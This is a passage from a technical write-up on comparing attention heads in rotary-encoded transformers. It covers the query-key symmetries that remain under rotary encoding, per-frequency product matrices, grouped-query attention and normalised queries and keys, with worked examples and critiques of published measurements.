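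Rotary encoding affects subspace comparisons less than product comparisons. R(t) is invertible, so the columns of P(t) span the same query subspace at every distance, and its rows span the same key subspace. The growth of key overlap in OLMo-2, for example, still describes the directions that heads read, but not the frequencies at which they use them.

### What freedom remains

Suppose we replace W_Q by W_Q A and W_K by W_K B. If both matrices have independent columns, the scores stay the same at every distance only if A R(t) B^T = R(t) for all t. At t = 0 this makes B the inverse transpose of A, as in a model without rotary encoding. The other distances then require

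A R(t) = R(t) A

so A must commute with all the rotations. Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, work out which matrices do. If the frequencies differ, A can't mix planes, because the mixed part would turn at the wrong speed.

Within a plane, A can't stretch one direction more than another. Doubling the first query coordinate and halving the first key coordinate cancels at distance zero. After a quarter turn, however, the doubled query coordinate multiplies the second key coordinate, which has not changed. That leaves one rotation and one scaling per plane:

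A_f = s (cos α · I + sin α · J)

Here J is a 90-degree rotation. With rotary encoding, a head of dimension 128 has 128 degrees of freedom, instead of 16,384, for changing its query and key matrices without changing its attention scores. Tran and colleagues proved that the only other symmetry on the query-key side of rotary attention is reordering whole heads.

van Breugel, Bondarenko and colleagues (2026), in *FPTQuant*, use these changes to prepare models for low-precision arithmetic. Their theorem as written also allows reflections, but a reflection reverses the direction of turning and gives the score for −t instead of t. Only the rotations work.

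Even with this smaller freedom, comparisons of raw keys are unreliable. Yao and colleagues point out that each plane can be scaled differently, so the lengths of keys and the angles between them still depend on an arbitrary choice. Weight decay discourages unequal scalings but not rotations, so 64 angles per head remain free. Bento and Seabra (2026), in *Gauge Quant*, considered these too few to help reduce extreme activations.

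Planes with equal frequencies could still mix, and the slowest planes have nearly equal frequencies. In Llama-2-7B, the rotation angles of the slowest two diverge by only about 1° over 1,000 tokens. Two heads that differ only in how they distribute directions over such planes therefore have almost the same scores at that range. Models such as Pythia rotate only a quarter of each head's dimensions, and the rest can still mix freely with one another.

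### Two matrices for each frequency

Let W_Q,f and W_K,f be the two columns of the query and key matrices that belong to the plane with frequency f. Rotating by the angle tf is the same as multiplying by cos(tf) I + sin(tf) J, so

P(t) = sum over f of [cos(tf) C_f + sin(tf) S_f]

C_f = W_Q,f W_K,f^T,  S_f = W_Q,f J W_K,f^T

If the query has coordinates q₁ and q₂ in this plane and the key has k₁ and k₂, C_f contributes q₁k₁ + q₂k₂ and S_f contributes q₂k₁ − q₁k₂. The scaled rotations that can still be applied to the projections change neither matrix, because they commute with J. Together, the C_f and S_f of all planes determine the head's scores at every distance.

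The plain product is the sum of the C_f. It loses the frequency of each C_f and omits every S_f.

*Fingerprint, Not Blueprint* (Li, 2026) shows how much the omission can matter. Li set all the S_f of one head to zero, which leaves its plain product unchanged, and tested the model on repeated random sequences. Changing a single head that normally attends to the previous token raised the loss from 0.52 to 2.24 in Pythia-410m and from 0.30 to 0.91 in Llama-3-8B. For 92–99% of heads, the intervention changed the loss by less than 0.01. The S_f are therefore critical for this task in a few heads, and a measurement based on plain products can't detect their removal.

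### Two heads with swapped frequencies

Suppose each token is a vector of four numbers and a head has two planes, a fast one that turns by 90° per token and a slow one that turns by 10°.

- Head E reads the first two coordinates with its fast plane and the last two with its slow plane, for both queries and keys.
- Head F reads the first two coordinates with its slow plane and the last two with its fast plane.

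For both heads, the plain product is the identity matrix, and the score at distance zero is x₁y₁ + x₂y₂ + x₃y₃ + x₄y₄. The table shows the scores when the query token and the key token are both e1.

| Tokens back | Head E | Head F |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.98 |
| 2 | −1 | 0.94 |
| 4 | 1 | 0.77 |
| 9 | 0 | 0 |

Head F gives high scores to recent copies of e1, and the scores fall slowly with distance. Head E gives high scores to copies exactly four tokens back and low scores to those two back. The heads have the same product nine tokens back, because one plane has turned by 810° and the other by 90°, which is the same rotation. Their products differ at every distance where the rotations differ.

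The plain products of heads E and F have a cosine similarity of 1, and the heads' query and key subspaces overlap fully. Yet at each frequency, the matrices of head E are orthogonal to those of head F.

### Comparing heads at each frequency

As Serret and colleagues note, all heads use the same rotation matrices, so a given frequency means the same thing in each head. The similarity of heads i and j at frequency f is

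s_ij(f) = (⟨C_f(i), C_f(j)⟩ + ⟨S_f(i), S_f(j)⟩) / (N_f(i) N_f(j))

where N_f = ‖W_Q,f‖ ‖W_K,f‖. To get a single figure for two heads, we add the numerators over all frequencies and divide by the heads' total norms, each being the square root of the sum of N_f² over the frequencies. This equals the similarity of the two families averaged over a very long range of distances. On texts of ordinary length, the slowest planes don't complete a turn, so it is more accurate to average over the distances that actually occur.

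The stacked spectrum described for GPT-2 also has a rotary version. On the query side, the contribution of one head at one frequency simplifies to

C_f C_f^T + S_f S_f^T = ‖W_K,f‖² W_Q,f W_Q,f^T

Adding this over the heads gives a spectrum for each frequency. In Llama-2-7B, the 32 heads together use at most 64 query directions per frequency, out of 4,096. The top two directions would hold all the energy if every head used the same plane, and about 4% if the heads were independent and random with equal norms.

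Scaling all heads to equal norms has a drawback here, because a head that barely uses a frequency then counts as much as one that relies on it. *Towards Economical Inference* (2025) plots four randomly chosen heads of Llama-2-7B and finds that they tend to concentrate on different frequencies. If most heads do this, they could read the same directions at different frequencies, as heads E and F do. Both the sum of the spectra over all frequencies and the separate spectra are worth reporting, because the sum would reveal that overlap and the separate spectra would show that the heads use the shared directions at different frequencies.

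*Full Attention Strikes Back* (2026) argues that heads retrieving related tokens from far back can work in a much smaller space of slow planes, because fast planes vary too quickly with distance. For such heads, a plain product restricted to the slow planes may be adequate.

With rotary encoding, converting a layer to shared projections would also require a fixed frequency for each shared plane, and each head would need an angle as well as a weight for that plane. Software differs in which columns it pairs into planes. A wrong pairing doesn't affect the plain product but makes C_f and S_f meaningless, so it is essential to check that C_f and S_f reproduce the model's own scores, as Li did.

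### Heads that share keys by design

Many rotary models also use grouped-query attention, in which several query heads share a key matrix. Qwen2.5-7B, for instance, has 28 query heads but only 4 key heads per layer, each of dimension 128. *TransMLA* (Meng, Yao and Zhang, 2025) shows that repeating each key matrix for all its query heads gives a 3,584 × 3,584 matrix with rank at most 512.

If we treated the 28 copies as separate heads, the overlap dimension would be at least 3,072, even if the four key matrices had no direction in common. The copies would also inflate pairwise overlap. Of the 378 pairs of heads, 84 share a key matrix and overlap fully. The others would overlap by 3.6% if the key matrices were random, so the average would be 25%. To measure what training contributes, we have to compare the four key matrices with each other, which gives only six pairs.

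As in a model without rotary encoding, all the heads in a group must share one A. By the count in *Multi-Head Self Attention is a Parameter Identification Mechanism* (2026), a layer of Llama-3-8B, which has 8 key heads, has 1,024 degrees of freedom. Thirty-two ordinary heads without rotary encoding would have 524,288.

This makes it easier to compare heads within a group. Any permitted change rotates and scales the query columns of all the group's heads in the same way, so it doesn't affect the cosine similarity of two heads' W_Q,f. We can therefore use that similarity directly, and it equals s_ij(f) because the keys cancel. We still need the full formula to compare heads in different groups.

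The heads in a group are not independent observations, either. Li reports that differences between groups account for 55–79% of the variance in measurements on Llama-3-8B's heads. *RACE* (2026) compresses stored keys by dropping whole planes. A key head and all its query heads must keep the same planes, so *RACE* computes its statistics for them together. A scrambled baseline should likewise draw one random reordering of the input coordinates per group and apply it to the group's key matrix and all its query matrices.

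### Normalised queries and keys

Some models rescale each query and key to a standard length after projection, often followed by a learned factor for each dimension. If D_Q and D_K are diagonal matrices of these factors, the score is proportional to

x^T W_Q D_Q R(t) D_K W_K^T y / (‖W_Q^T x‖ ‖W_K^T y‖)

The numerator is a product family that includes the learned factors, but the denominator depends on W_Q W_Q^T and W_K W_K^T, which the product family does not determine.

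Two heads with the same plain product can give different scores once queries and keys are normalised to length 1. For example, without rotation or learned factors, one head has W_Q = [e1, e2] and W_K = [e3, 0.1 e4], and the other has W_Q = [e1, 0.1 e2] and W_K = [e3, e4]. For the query token e2 and the key token e3 + e4, both heads give a score of 0.1 before normalisation. After normalisation, the first head gives 0.10 and the second gives 0.71.

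Normalisation also changes the freedom to alter the query and key matrices without altering attention. Multiplying all of a head's queries by 10 no longer has any effect, so the norm of the product does not indicate how sharply the head attends. Van Breugel and colleagues observe that rotations within planes no longer preserve attention when each dimension has its own learned factor. Without these factors, only the rotations remain valid, although the paper gives this as true of its other changes too. Scaling planes by different amounts changes the lengths of queries and keys differently for each token, and normalisation does not undo that.

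A sound comparison of normalised heads therefore needs the product family, the learned factors, and the matrices W_Q W_Q^T and W_K W_K^T, the last two each up to an overall scale. The similarities O'Neill and colleagues computed from plain products describe only part of this information.

### What published measurements leave open

Several studies have applied the plain product to rotary models, including Kobayashi and colleagues for single heads in Llama 2 and Han and colleagues to estimate the rank of heads in OLMo-2. The exact rank is the same at every distance, but the effective rank can vary. If a plane has W_Q,f = W_K,f = [e1, 0.1 e2], its singular values are 1 and 0.01 at distance zero and 0.1 and 0.1 after a quarter turn, so the effective rank rises from about 1.06 to 2. A head that looks low-rank in its plain product may therefore use more directions at other distances.

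*Ghost in the Transformer* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) computed the singular values of W_Q W_K^T for whole layers of models including Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B. It combined these with the spectra of the value-output products to identify models derived from one another. The plain product suits that purpose because a fine-tuned model keeps most of its parent's spectrum. It would be weak evidence that heads share query-key subspaces, because it sums over heads as well as rotary frequencies.

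No published study from 2025 or 2026 appears to measure sharing between heads with the full product family. Li uses the full family but analyses heads one at a time.

The closest measurement comes from *Align Attention Heads Before Merging Them*, which aligned the keys of LLaMA2-7B's heads using one rotation angle per plane, as rotary encoding requires. The alignment made the heads' keys much more similar. High similarity after alignment means that two heads' keys match at the same frequencies, which is more relevant here than a comparison of plain products.

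However, the comparison does not subtract each head's average key. If two heads have nearly constant keys, like those that Cheng and colleagues found in other rotary models, choosing 64 angles is enough to make the keys point the same way in every plane. If the keys were unrelated random vectors, this alignment would raise their cosine similarity from about 0 to about 0.79. The rise in LLaMA2-7B therefore need not come from heads that respond to tokens in similar ways.
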